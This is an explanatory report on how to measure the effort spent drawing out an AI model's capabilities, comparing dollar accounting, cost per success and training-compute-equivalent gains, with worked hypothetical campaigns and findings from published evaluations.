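# Measuring AI elicitation effort in dollars or training-compute equivalents

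## Elicitation effort and the reasons for wanting one unit

Elicitation is the work of getting a trained AI model to show its full ability. Testers write better prompts, give the model tools, let it try a problem several times, or train it a little further on the kind of task they want to measure. Elicitation effort is the resources this work takes. Companies that build models, independent testers and government institutes all do elicitation, for instance to learn whether a model could find and exploit a software vulnerability. The effort is awkward to measure because human work is counted in hours and machine use in quite different units.

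A developer first pretrains a model by feeding it very large amounts of varied text, images or audio, from which it picks up general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks, such as a collection of radiology images. Inference is running the model to get an answer. Testers count inference in tokens, the short chunks of text (a word or part of one) that the model reads and writes. A scaffold is the program around the model that gives it tools and memory and lets it work through many steps. A model inside a scaffold is called an agent.

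At all of these stages, chips do arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP, the physical unit of compute. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, with 1e26 meaning a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The largest training runs probably passed that level in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a run of 1e24 FLOP is two orders of magnitude smaller than a run of 1e26.

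### Why a score is a lower bound

An agent that completes a task has shown that it can do it, but a failure shows only that the model failed with the prompts, tools and token limit it was given. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound on what a system can do.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and the security company Irregular each gave models far larger budgets than usual on private hacking tasks. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of tokens added about the same number of percentage points. Older models gained less from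 larger budgets, so testing them with small budgets understated their abilities only slightly. AISI cautions that its evidence covers only cyber tasks, and that results from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models) suggest the pattern may not hold for all software engineering work.

Changing the scaffold can matter more than adding tokens. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for Astra. With a standard scaffold, it scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With a scaffold that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long histories, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. These are the best scores on each scaffold, at different reasoning settings. With both at the maximum setting, the second scaffold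 still reached 98.6%, for about $17,000. A reader who saw only the first result would have underrated the model, and might have taken the larger bill as evidence of a thorough test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same sensitivity in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when engineers switched on two settings.

Such jumps can happen because some failures are easy to fix. METR's (2024) elicitation guidelines distinguish "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a bug fix or a small amount of training removes them. For example, the agent's code may accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a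 tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR advises testers to work through the failures on a practice set of tasks and then score the model on a separate test set, so that the result reflects what moderate further effort could achieve. METR called these recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. If this distinction is right, an afternoon spent fixing a truncated prompt can raise a score more than a month spent on a real limitation, so the size of a gain is a poor measure of the effort behind it.

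A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if nothing has inflated it. A model that saw the questions during training can score above its ability, as both METR and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warn. Feedback during the test is a subtler problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, and in one condition the software told them after each submission whether it was correct. A score from that condition is a fair lower bound for a user who can check answers automatically, but it may be too high for a user who can't.

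Readers of an evaluation result therefore need to know how hard the testers tried. Later users and attackers will try prompts and tools that the testers did not think of, and if the developer releases the weights (the numbers that make up the model), nobody can stop them from fine-tuning the model. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), an analysis of who should answer for offensive uses of AI, concludes that a provider should publish its capability results as a lower bound, together with the elicitation conditions.

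Few publications give a full account of elicitation effort. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited academic evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models state whether the reasoning mode was on or off. Even that would be a minimal disclosure, well short of an account of effort. They argue that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is a claim about a testing configuration. Developers' own reports also have gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 against *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and found that detailed documentation of elicitation conditions was among the weak areas across the industry.

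### The inputs, and the trouble with ranking them

Elicitation effort consists mostly of four inputs. Engineers spend hours writing prompts and scaffolds, fixing bugs and reading transcripts. The model uses tokens to attempt the tasks. Fine-tuning takes compute, which teams usually count in GPU-hours (one chip working for one hour). Experiment compute covers trials, such as discarded fine-tuning runs, and any computation an agent launches while working on a task.

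The sample disclosures in *STREAM (ChemBio)* report effort in a mix of units. In one, a fictional developer reports a core team of six full-time researchers over eight weeks, 120 person-hours from outside specialists and 40 hours of consultation with domain experts. The model could write up to 16,384 tokens per response, had up to 120 seconds for each, and produced five responses per question, of which the testers kept the best. This disclosure is far better than usual practice, but readers still could not calculate a total even for the machine effort, because the token and time figures are caps on single responses and the text doesn't give the total the team used.

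Real evaluations also use different units. AISI capped its runs in tokens, while Irregular capped them at 1,000 turns, a turn being one step of the agent. McFadyen and colleagues wanted to compare their budgets with the usual published ones, which were set in tokens, turns or elapsed hours. For two of the benchmarks, they had to estimate the conversion by measuring how many tokens their own agents had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped them. This took a lot of work even though they were comparing only inference, with no human labor to convert.

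When elicitation takes both labor and compute, ranking two efforts can require a conversion rate between them. In a hypothetical example, two teams work on the same model. Team A uses 800 engineer hours and 2 billion tokens, and Team B uses 200 hours and 20 billion tokens. If Team B had used more of both, its effort would clearly be larger. Instead, the ranking depends on how many tokens give the same improvement as one hour of engineering. At 10 million tokens per hour, Team A's effort is 800 + 200 = 1,000 hours and Team B's is 200 + 2,000 = 2,200. At 100 million tokens per hour, Team A's is 820 and Team B's is 400. The order flips at 30 million, and we can't tell from the teams' records whether the true rate is above or below that, if a single true rate exists.

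With a single unit, evaluators could tell which team tried harder. A government institute with a few weeks of access could compare its effort with what a well-funded attacker might spend in a year. A developer could check whether this year's model scored higher because it is better or because the team worked on it longer. While hours and tokens are counted separately, these comparisons are possible only when one effort used far more of both.

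### Resources spent, compute used and equivalent gain

People use the words "compute" and "cost" for three different quantities here, and a good deal of confusion follows.

The resources spent are an input. They are the hours, tokens and GPU-hours in the team's records.

The compute physically used is the number of FLOP the chips performed during the campaign. It excludes engineer hours and does not depend on whether the score changed.

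The compute-equivalent gain measures an output, the improvement in a model's score. It is the factor by which researchers would have had to multiply the original pretraining compute to get the same improvement.

The compute a technique uses and the training compute its gain is equivalent to can differ by many orders of magnitude. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated both for a range of techniques from the published literature. One was InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of fine-tuning a language model to follow instructions. The fine-tuning took about 0.31% of the compute of pretraining, but the gain on instruction following was equivalent to more than 3,900 times the original training compute. That is over a million times the compute the fine-tuning used. On many other language benchmarks, the same fine-tuning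 brought no gain. Both figures leave out the labor of the people who supplied the example answers and preferences, because Davidson and colleagues did not estimate its cost.

So a sentence like "the testers put 1e24 FLOP into elicitation" is ambiguous. It could mean that the testers used that much compute, which anyone with the usage logs could verify, or that elicitation improved the score on some particular test by as much as an estimated 1e24 FLOP of extra training would have.

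### A hypothetical campaign

One invented example can carry all of these quantities. No team ran this campaign, and the numbers are round on purpose.

| Quantity | Hypothetical amount |
|---|---|
| Pretraining compute of the model | 1e26 FLOP |
| Engineer time | 400 hours |
| Inference | 10 billion tokens |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 H100 GPU-hours |
| Score on test A before the campaign | 40% |
| Score on test A after the campaign | 54% |

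The first row describes the model before any elicitation, and the next three list the resources spent. The token and GPU-hour totals include the trial runs. The H100 is an Nvidia data-center chip.

The compute physically used can be estimated from the chip-hours and the token count. An H100 performs at most about 1e15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Over 5,000 hours, or 18 million seconds, the fine-tuning therefore used at most 1.8e22 FLOP, and in practice less, because chips seldom run at their peak. For inference, a common rule of thumb is two operations per token for each parameter (adjustable number in the model) used. If 500 billion parameters are used, that makes 1e12 FLOP per token and 1e22 for the 10 billion tokens, or less where the software reuses earlier calculations. Together, fine-tuning and inference come to just under 3e22 FLOP, about 0.03%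 of the pretraining compute. This figure excludes the 400 hours of engineering.

The compute-equivalent gain depends on how scores on test A rise with pretraining compute, which the table doesn't show. If a model with five times the pretraining compute would have scored 54% with the plain setup that gave 40%, the gain is 5. The campaign was then equivalent to an extra 4e26 FLOP of pretraining, more than 10,000 times the compute it used. If twice the pretraining compute would have been enough, the campaign was equivalent to an extra 1e26 FLOP, still more than 3,000 times the compute it used.

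Researchers would summarize this campaign in three different ways. Some would price the hours, tokens and chip time in dollars and plot the score against the total, like the score curves METR describes in a 2026 note on measures of agent capability. Others would follow Davidson and colleagues and state how much extra pretraining compute would have produced the same 14 points. The rest would report each row of the table separately, along with the test conditions, without converting them to a common unit.

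## The case for counting everything in dollars

People who want to count elicitation effort in dollars start from the fact that a lab seeking a higher score can hire another engineer, buy more tokens or rent more chips, all from one budget. In a note comparing AI agents with human researchers, METR (2026) argues that money, including the cost of experiments, directly measures what a lab considers when choosing between human and agent labor. METR finds hours more awkward when experiments take up much of the spending, because chip time must then be converted into hypothetical hours of work. In METR's own trial on NanoGPT, a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs.

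Attackers and customers also have budgets. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that when attackers can aim at many targets and retry after a failure, their main barrier is often the cost of another attempt, so a defender learns more from a price than from a success rate. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies choosing an AI product likewise care about what they will pay, not about technical proxies such as the number of parameters.

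Market prices also supply the conversion rate that was missing from the comparison between Team A (800 engineer hours and 2 billion tokens) and Team B (200 hours and 20 billion tokens). At $150 an hour and $5 per million tokens, an hour costs as much as 30 million tokens, and each team spent $130,000. At $4 per million tokens, Team A spent $128,000 and Team B $110,000.

These totals measure what each team gave up, which may differ from what it gained. Prices reflect how much hours and tokens improve a score only if the team spends well. If another $150 of tokens (30 million) would raise the score more than another hour of engineering at the same price, a sensible team moves money from engineers to tokens until the two bring the same improvement. A team with a fixed staff and free tokens has no reason to reach that balance.

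### The price of the hypothetical campaign

The invented campaign from the previous section used three kinds of resources, and pricing them takes three assumptions.

| Input | Amount | Assumed price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer time | 400 hours | $150 per hour | $60,000 |
| Inference | 10 billion tokens | $5 per million tokens | $50,000 |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 GPU-hours | $2.50 per GPU-hour | $12,500 |
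| Total | | | $122,500 |

The wage is the one METR uses. It corresponds to $300,000 a year, which METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher, and excludes the cost of benefits and office space.

The token price is an average, because providers charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of how to evaluate agents, gives Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 5 as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, the average is $5 if the model reads five tokens for every three it writes. Agents often read a much larger share than that, because they reread their history at each step. If nine tokens in ten were read, the average would be $2.80 and the whole campaign would cost $100,500.

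The campaign gained 14 points at an average cost of $8,750 per point. That average is a poor predictor of what the next point would cost, since a few cheap bug fixes may account for most of the gain.

### Score curves

Evaluators need scores at many levels of spending to see how much an additional dollar improves the result. METR's 2026 note on measures of agent capability reviews metrics that summarize the score curve s(x), the score an agent reaches when total spending is x. In principle x can be money, tokens or time, but putting agents and humans on the same chart requires one unit for both, and METR considers money the more natural choice. It adds that the ideal x "should include all costs", such as the cost of running an experiment, and not only inference or human time. That supports the dollar view of what belongs in the total. However, METR generally leaves the choice of metric to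 the reader.

Kapoor and colleagues found a good example of what readers miss when a score is reported without its cost. They ran several coding agents five times each on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. LATS, an agent that searches through many possible solutions, solved 88.0% of them for $134.50. A very simple method, which asked the same model up to five times with slightly more randomness each time, solved 93.2% for $2.45. Nearly all the tokens for both methods came from the same provider, so the cost ratio of more than 50 to 1 doesn't depend on that day's prices.

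Two invented models show how the ways of reading a curve differ.

| Total spending | Score of model P | Score of model Q |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30% | 36% |
| $1,000 | 40% | 39% |
| $10,000 | 50% | 40% |

Evaluators usually compare models' scores at a fixed budget. Here, which model leads depends on the budget chosen, since Q leads at $100 and P leads by ten points at $10,000.

Evaluators can also fix a target score and find the least spending needed to reach it. P needs $1,000 to reach 40%, and Q needs $10,000. To reach 50%, P needs $10,000, and Q may not get there at any budget. This is a good measure of how cheap a known ability has become, but it gives no figure for a model that never reaches the target.

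A third approach is to report the score where the curve flattens. This works for Q, but P's curve is still climbing at $10,000, so any score reported for it depends on where spending stopped. METR suggests reporting the rate of climb in such cases. P gains ten points for each tenfold increase in spending, or about three points per doubling. AISI found the same kind of pattern on its hacking tasks. For results without a ceiling, such as how much faster a program runs, a power law may fit better. If ten times the money always doubles the speedup, the elasticity (the ratio of the two changes on a logarithmic scale) is log 2 / log 10, or about 0.3, at every budget.

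The evaluator can instead put a dollar value on the score. If each point is worth $100 to the user, P's score is worth $3,000 at the lowest budget, $4,000 at the middle one and $5,000 at the highest. After subtracting the spending, the user gains $2,900 at the lowest budget and $3,000 at the middle one, but loses $5,000 at the highest. The middle budget is best, and it makes P worth as much to this user as a free model that scores 30%. METR calls that 30% the expenditure-adjusted score. It gives a clear answer to a buyer who knows what a point is worth, but a safety evaluator usually doesn't know, so a curve with a stated budget limit is probably the more honest report.

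The philosopher Toby Ord points out that an agent can be making progress even while its cost curve looks flat. He looked at METR's curves of cost against the length of task that agents and people could complete. Human cost rose roughly in proportion to length, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task, while every agent's curve eventually flattened. Some of the agents' curves rose again at the very end because those models didn't give an answer until the last available moment.

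*Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of offensive and defensive security agents, capped each run in dollars and then calculated the success rate at every smaller amount, so one set of runs gave the whole curve of success against spending. METR warns that such a curve matches one built from separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behavior doesn't depend on how much it expects to have left. The agents in this study didn't know their cost or token budgets, so the condition roughly holds. But an agent that knew it had only $5 might have planned better, so the curve may understate what a small budget can do.

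Some limits have no obvious price. An institute with three weeks of access to a model can't buy a fourth week, and an agent may have a fixed number of chances to check its answer against the scorer. METR says evaluators would have to convert such resources to dollars or hold them at a stated level. Holding them at a stated level seems better when nobody sells the resource.

### Expected cost per success

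When an agent either solves a task or fails it, its score is a probability of success, which can be combined with the price of an attempt to get the expected cost of a success. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and N is the expected number of attempts needed to get the first success. The agent always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it fails and has to start again, so N = 1 + (1 − p)N. Solving for N gives 1/p, so the expected cost of a success is c/p.

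An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 5% of the time costs $40 per success. One that costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 50% of the time costs $20 per success, so it is cheaper to use despite its higher price per attempt.

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El et al., 2025) defines its measure this way for a single problem and a single model. Irregular estimates the same quantity by dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes, and gives two examples from its hacking challenges. On one, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 each, or $224 per success. On the other, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success. Irregular would treat such challenges as practically solved, although a reader who saw only the percentages might have concluded that the model couldn't solve either one.

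The cost of an attack has to include the failed runs. On the second challenge, a successful run cost $7.15 on average because the model stopped once it reached the goal. Failed runs often continued to the limit. Quoting $7.15 as the price of an attack would understate it by a factor of more than 100.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same from one attempt to the next, so it can be badly wrong when p is an average over many tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of a test and never solves the other half, at $10 per attempt. The average success rate is 50%, which gives $20 per success, but the true cost per success is $10 on the first half and infinite on the second. Real tests show milder versions of this. Kapoor and colleagues cite results for AlphaCode, a programming system that solved close to 0% of problems with one attempt, over 15% with 1,000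 and over 30% with a million. A problem counted as solved if one of the system's ten best answers was right. If every problem had the same chance of success per attempt, and the system picked its ten answers well, a million attempts would have solved practically all of them. Erol and colleagues avoid this averaging error by calculating the cost of each problem separately. They also let a human expert take over wherever that is cheaper, which keeps the total finite.

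Cost per success is also only meaningful if the user can recognize a success. Erol and colleagues told a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, to guess at random on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. By their formula, a correct answer cost about $0.0002. The lowest cost for a model that tried to answer, with a human expert as backup, was $8.07. A random guess is right about one time in four, so four guesses yield one correct answer on average, but the user can't tell which one it is. Hacking tasks usually don't have this problem, because an attacker can see whether the break-in worked.

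The cost of checking each attempt belongs in c. If a person has to spend $5 worth of time on every attempt, the first agent above costs $7 / 0.05 = $140 per success and the second costs $15 / 0.5 = $30, so the gap grows from a factor of two to almost five. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) warns that a cost per solved task is only as reliable as the verification behind it. In one of its cases, measuring electrical distortion at only some frequencies gave a few percent, while measuring the full spectrum gave about 41%. Passing an agent on the first figure would have made its cost per solved task look too low.

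A failed break-in can also alert the defenders or close the route, as Irregular acknowledges, leaving the attacker only a few tries. With three tries, an agent with a 5% success rate has a 14% chance of at least one success, and an agent with a 50% rate has an 88% chance. For a careful state-backed group, those chances matter far more than $40 and $20.

Even when a retry costs nothing beyond the price of the attempt, expected cost is only an average, and Erol and colleagues note that their measure ignores the spread around it. The agent that succeeds 5% of the time at $2 per attempt has about an 8% chance of no success after spending $100. For the other agent, the chance is about one in a thousand.

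If an agent never succeeds, the formula gives an infinite expected cost, which is too strong a conclusion from a limited test. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before giving up, including on tools and human help, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one the testers dropped after $2. As a rough rule, after n failures in a row, with n reasonably large, success rates up to about 3/n remain plausible at the usual 95% level. The expected cost per success could therefore be as low as a third of the money already spent, so spending $10,000 without a success rules out expected costs below roughly $3,300. This bound is useful to safety evaluators, but they can calculate it only if they record their spending.

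### List price and the developer's own cost

The $50,000 for tokens in the hypothetical campaign is what an outside customer would pay. A developer runs the model on its own chips. If that costs it $1 per million tokens, the tokens cost $10,000 and the campaign costs $82,500, about a third less for the same work. Ranking the two teams by spending would make it look as if the outside team had tried harder.

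Kapoor and colleagues would keep dollars out of what they call model evaluation, the scientific comparison of models, partly because some developers get lower costs from their scale and prices change over time, so the measure would shift even if the models did not. They favor dollars for decisions about which product to buy. Elicitation studies can serve either purpose. Dollars suit the question of what an attacker with $100,000 could get out of a model, since the attacker is in the position of a buyer. A dollar total can mislead in a scientific comparison, such as whether this year's model is better than last year's after equal effort.

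Prices also differ for reasons unrelated to the amount of computation. In June 2024 the hosting company Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B, according to Kapoor and colleagues, although the two models use about the same number of parameters per token. Wages vary at least as much. Erol and colleagues estimated that an expert's answer to one GPQA-Diamond question costs $58 at American rates and $23 to $29 at Indian rates. Small models looked slightly better in their comparison when the cheaper experts were the backup, because failures cost less to fix.

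Researchers have worked out dollar costs in several ways. *Beyond Success Rate* used average prices across three providers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* estimates the cost of some open-weight models because the researchers ran them on their own GPUs. One of its tables has separate columns for calculated and real costs. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026), a study of how to choose a coding agent on a limited budget, warns that published costs and costs from a small sample may not match the cost of a full run.

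The list price is probably the best default for a published figure, since outsiders can check it. When chips are scarce, it can also be close to the developer's real cost, because the company could have sold the tokens it used for testing. When chips are idle, the real cost is closer to the running cost. An attacker's cost may differ from both. Irregular points out that a skilled group with its own tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluator did, while a group that can't rebuild the evaluator's setup may pay more, and it advises leaving a margin for that.

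Irregular and Kapoor et al. both recommend reporting token counts next to the dollar figure so that readers can apply their own prices. In doing so, these supporters of dollar accounting concede that a total without quantities loses information that nobody can recover later.

### One-time and recurring costs

Elicitation has one-time costs, such as building a scaffold or fine-tuning a model, and costs that recur with every attempt at a task, such as tokens. Kapoor and colleagues call these fixed and variable costs.

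The usual rule is to spread the one-time cost over the successes it helps produce. If F is the one-time cost, S the number of successes, c the cost of an attempt and p its success rate, the full cost per success is F/S + c/p. Suppose the $122,500 campaign doubles the success rate of a $2 attempt from 5% to 10%, which cuts the recurring cost per success from $40 to $20. A user who needs ten successes would pay $12,250 + $20 = $12,270 for each, far more than the $40 each would cost without the campaign. A user who needs 100,000 would pay about $21 each. The campaign pays for itself after $122,500 / $20 = 6,125 successes.

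Kapoor and colleagues compared the setup and running costs of two methods on HotPotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document. The first method searched automatically for good example answers to put in the prompt. For GPT-3.5, the search cost about $2.71, and the resulting agent then cost 17 cents per 100 questions. A simpler method reached similar accuracy and cost 3 cents to set up and 38 cents per 100 questions. The search method became cheaper overall after about 1,350 questions.

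For elicitation, S is often unknown, and different people would choose different values. A company with millions of users can treat the cost of a scaffold as almost nothing per use. An attacker who needs a single break-in can't, unless someone has published the scaffold, which brings F close to zero for that attacker. The cost of fine-tuning is harder to spread over many uses than the cost of a scaffold, because a fine-tuned model stops being useful when a better one replaces it, while engineers can often adapt a scaffold to the next model.

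A tester who reuses last year's scaffold can defensibly count its cost in two ways. If the scaffold took 400 hours to build, at a cost of $60,000, and serves four models, each model's share is $15,000. A newcomer repeating the test on one model would have to pay the full $60,000. The share is right for the tester's own accounts. The full cost is a better measure of how hard someone tried to draw out a model's abilities, because the model got the benefit of all 400 hours.

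## The case for training-compute equivalents

Spending records don't show how much a model improved, and a gain in test points is hard to interpret without knowing the test. In December 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as a multiple of pretraining compute. They applied it to post-training enhancements, techniques that improve a model after its initial training. These range from adding a few solved examples to the prompt to fine-tuning a model to use a web browser.

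### Why training compute

The first argument for training-compute equivalents is that points on different tests are not comparable. Ten more points on MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, may be a larger or smaller advance than ten more points on a multiple-choice knowledge test. Some language tests measure how badly the model predicts the next word instead of awarding points.

The second reason is that pretraining compute is a fairly good guide to general ability. As developers use more of it, a model's prediction errors fall along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, and its scores on a wide range of tasks tend to rise. This makes the size of a gain easier to understand. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold per year. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain of 5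 matches about 14 months of growth.

Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability when training methods differ. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. This doesn't refute Davidson and colleagues, who define compute-equivalent gain relative to a family of models that share a training method. But to use their definition, testers need scores from such a family, and outsiders often can't get them.

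A third advantage is that the unit, by definition, contains no market prices, although Davidson and colleagues don't make this argument. The hypothetical campaign cost $122,500 at list prices and $82,500 at the developer's own cost, but its compute-equivalent gain was the same in both cases. Changes in wages or chip rents wouldn't alter the gain either, though better training methods could. Regulators who already set limits in training compute could state a safety margin in the same unit, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests.

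### The procedure

The calculation has four steps.

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its score p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, this time with the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the compute with which a model would reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C to get the gain.

C and C′ should each be the least training compute needed to reach the corresponding score. A developer can spend the same compute training a large model on little text or a small model on a lot, and some splits work much better than others. If the comparison model's compute was split badly, part of the measured gain would come from its poor training.

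Step 3 is the hard one, because usually nobody has trained a model with exactly C′.

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, had used a similar idea for systems that learn from rewards. One of their examples was StarPilot, a video game in which a player earns one point for each enemy destroyed and ten for finishing the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but averaging 15 or 20 takes little more, so scores rise unevenly with training. The paper therefore replaced the score with intrinsic performance, the minimum compute needed to train a model of any size in the family to that score. In these terms, C is the plain model's intrinsic performance, C′ is the enhanced model's, and the compute-equivalent gain is their ratio.

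Hilton and colleagues can't extrapolate to scores that no model in the family has reached, unless some other measure of performance happens to rise smoothly with compute. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes such a measure, based on the Elo ratings used in chess, and reports reliable extrapolation over up to two orders of magnitude of training compute. Testers of the largest models face the same limit, since no larger plain model exists for comparison.

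### The lower bound: a verifier for math problems

Researchers can skip step 3 if a small enhanced model beats a larger plain one. To match the enhanced model, a plain model would need more training compute than the larger one had, so the ratio of the two models' training compute is a lower bound on the gain.

The best-known example comes from Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems, and kept about 1,000 for testing. They fine-tuned a model on the rest and had it write 100 solutions to each training problem. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution reached the right answer. On each test problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the system submitted the one the verifier rated highest.

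With the full training set, a model of 6 billion parameters with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion parameters without one. Both came from the GPT-3 family, whose models all read 300 billion tokens in pretraining, so their training compute was proportional to their size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26 and conclude that the gain is greater than 26. (Dividing 175 by 6 gives 29. The lower figure fits the 6.7 billion parameters they give elsewhere for a GPT-3 model of about this size.)

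Training the verifier took about 0.05% of the pretraining compute. At test time, the system had to write and rate 100 solutions, so each answer took about 200 times as much compute. Pretraining the larger model took about 3e23 FLOP more than pretraining the smaller one. Assuming 200 tokens per solution, answering one question with the small model and its verifier takes about 5e14 FLOP more than answering it once with the large model. By this rough calculation, the small model with its verifier reaches this score with less total compute until users have asked about 600 million questions.

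The figure of 26 has two weaknesses. Verification didn't help when the training set was small, so the gain also depends on the number of training examples. The GPT-3 family also doesn't meet the requirement of compute-efficient training. Its models were all trained on the same amount of text, which was probably more than ideal for the small ones and less than ideal for the large ones. Davidson and colleagues note that an undertrained large model inflates the estimate and an overtrained small model deflates it, so the figure could be too high or too low.

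### The fitted curve

The lower bound can be far below the true gain, and it isn't available at all when no larger plain model exists. For these cases, Davidson and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the scores of plain models at three or more sizes and reading C′ from it. Often they use a straight line against the logarithm of compute. If b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, the formula becomes

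gain = 10^((p* − p)/b).

Davidson and colleagues applied the formula to LATS, the tree-searching agent from the previous section, which scored 71 on HotPotQA, compared with 32 for a simpler agent. In other experiments, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on this test by 15 points, and they estimate that GPT-4 had ten times the training compute. By the formula, LATS's 39-point gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(39/15), or about 400. They call this estimate very uncertain, because a line through two points fits perfectly whether or not the real relationship is linear. The same kind of calculation gave a factor of about 8 for a later math verifier that learned from human ratings of each reasoning step.

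The two methods can give very different estimates for the same result. Researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a Google language model, on carefully cleaned scientific papers. On MATH, the fine-tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat the plain version with 540 billion. The lower bound is therefore 67, while the fitted line gives 1,700. When the fine-tuned model also answered each question many times and submitted its most common answer, the fitted gain rose to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues describe some of these numbers as implausibly high and suspect that the line doesn't describe the real relationship. The formula easily produces such numbers when extra compute barely helps on a test, because b is then close to zero and even a modest improvement in points becomes an enormous multiple.

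Extrapolating from a fitted line also means assuming that only the scale of training will change. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their fine-tuned models' scores, naively by their own account, and estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K. Their largest model was about 57,000 times smaller. Models far smaller than the estimate have since passed 80% through better data and methods.

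An S-shaped curve may be a better choice than a straight line near the top of a test, since no score can exceed 100%. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fits a curve of this kind to the best benchmark scores at each level of pretraining compute. The choice of curve matters a great deal for strong models. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 40% to 60%. On a straight line through those points, with compute on a log scale, any 14-point improvement is equivalent to 5 times as much compute. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% also gives 5 times for an improvement from 40% to 54%, but it gives 48 times for an improvement from 80% to 94%.

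Zhang and colleagues' curve describes models with the usual post-training of their time, so comparing an elicitation campaign with it would measure only what the campaign adds to ordinary practice. The same campaign's gain would look much larger if compared with models fresh from pretraining. Researchers therefore need to state the baseline when they publish a gain.

### What the 2023 survey found

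Davidson and colleagues applied the methods above to published results for 14 enhancements, usually from the paper that introduced each one, and ran no experiments of their own. The table lists some of their estimates, each for a kind of test on which the enhancement did well.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of pretraining | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
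| Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | more than 20 | 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning a model to browse the web | more than 13 | 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting a model to reason step by step | more than 9 | none | 10 |
| LATS, on programming problems | more than 10 | none | about 80 |
| Verifier for math problems | more than 26 | 0.05% | 200 |
| Choosing among thousands of candidate programs | about 6 | 0.45% | less than 2 |
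| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's answers | about 10 | 2.5% | 1 |

Most of the gains were equivalent to increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some to increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the pretraining compute, and Davidson and colleagues found no case above 10%. Most techniques left inference compute unchanged, but a few raised it a hundredfold or more. Techniques with larger gains tended to need more compute for either fine-tuning or inference.

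Several features of the survey probably inflate its estimates of the gains. People who invent a technique choose tests on which it does well, and are more likely to publish a comparison with a larger model that lacks the technique if the result favors the technique. Davidson and colleagues also kept the highest valid estimate for each test, although they used the best available baseline without the technique. When they re-estimated the gain from step-by-step reasoning on less mathematical tests, using models that were probably better trained, they found a gain of at most 2. They have little confidence in any single estimate but think the whole set is informative about the typical benefit.

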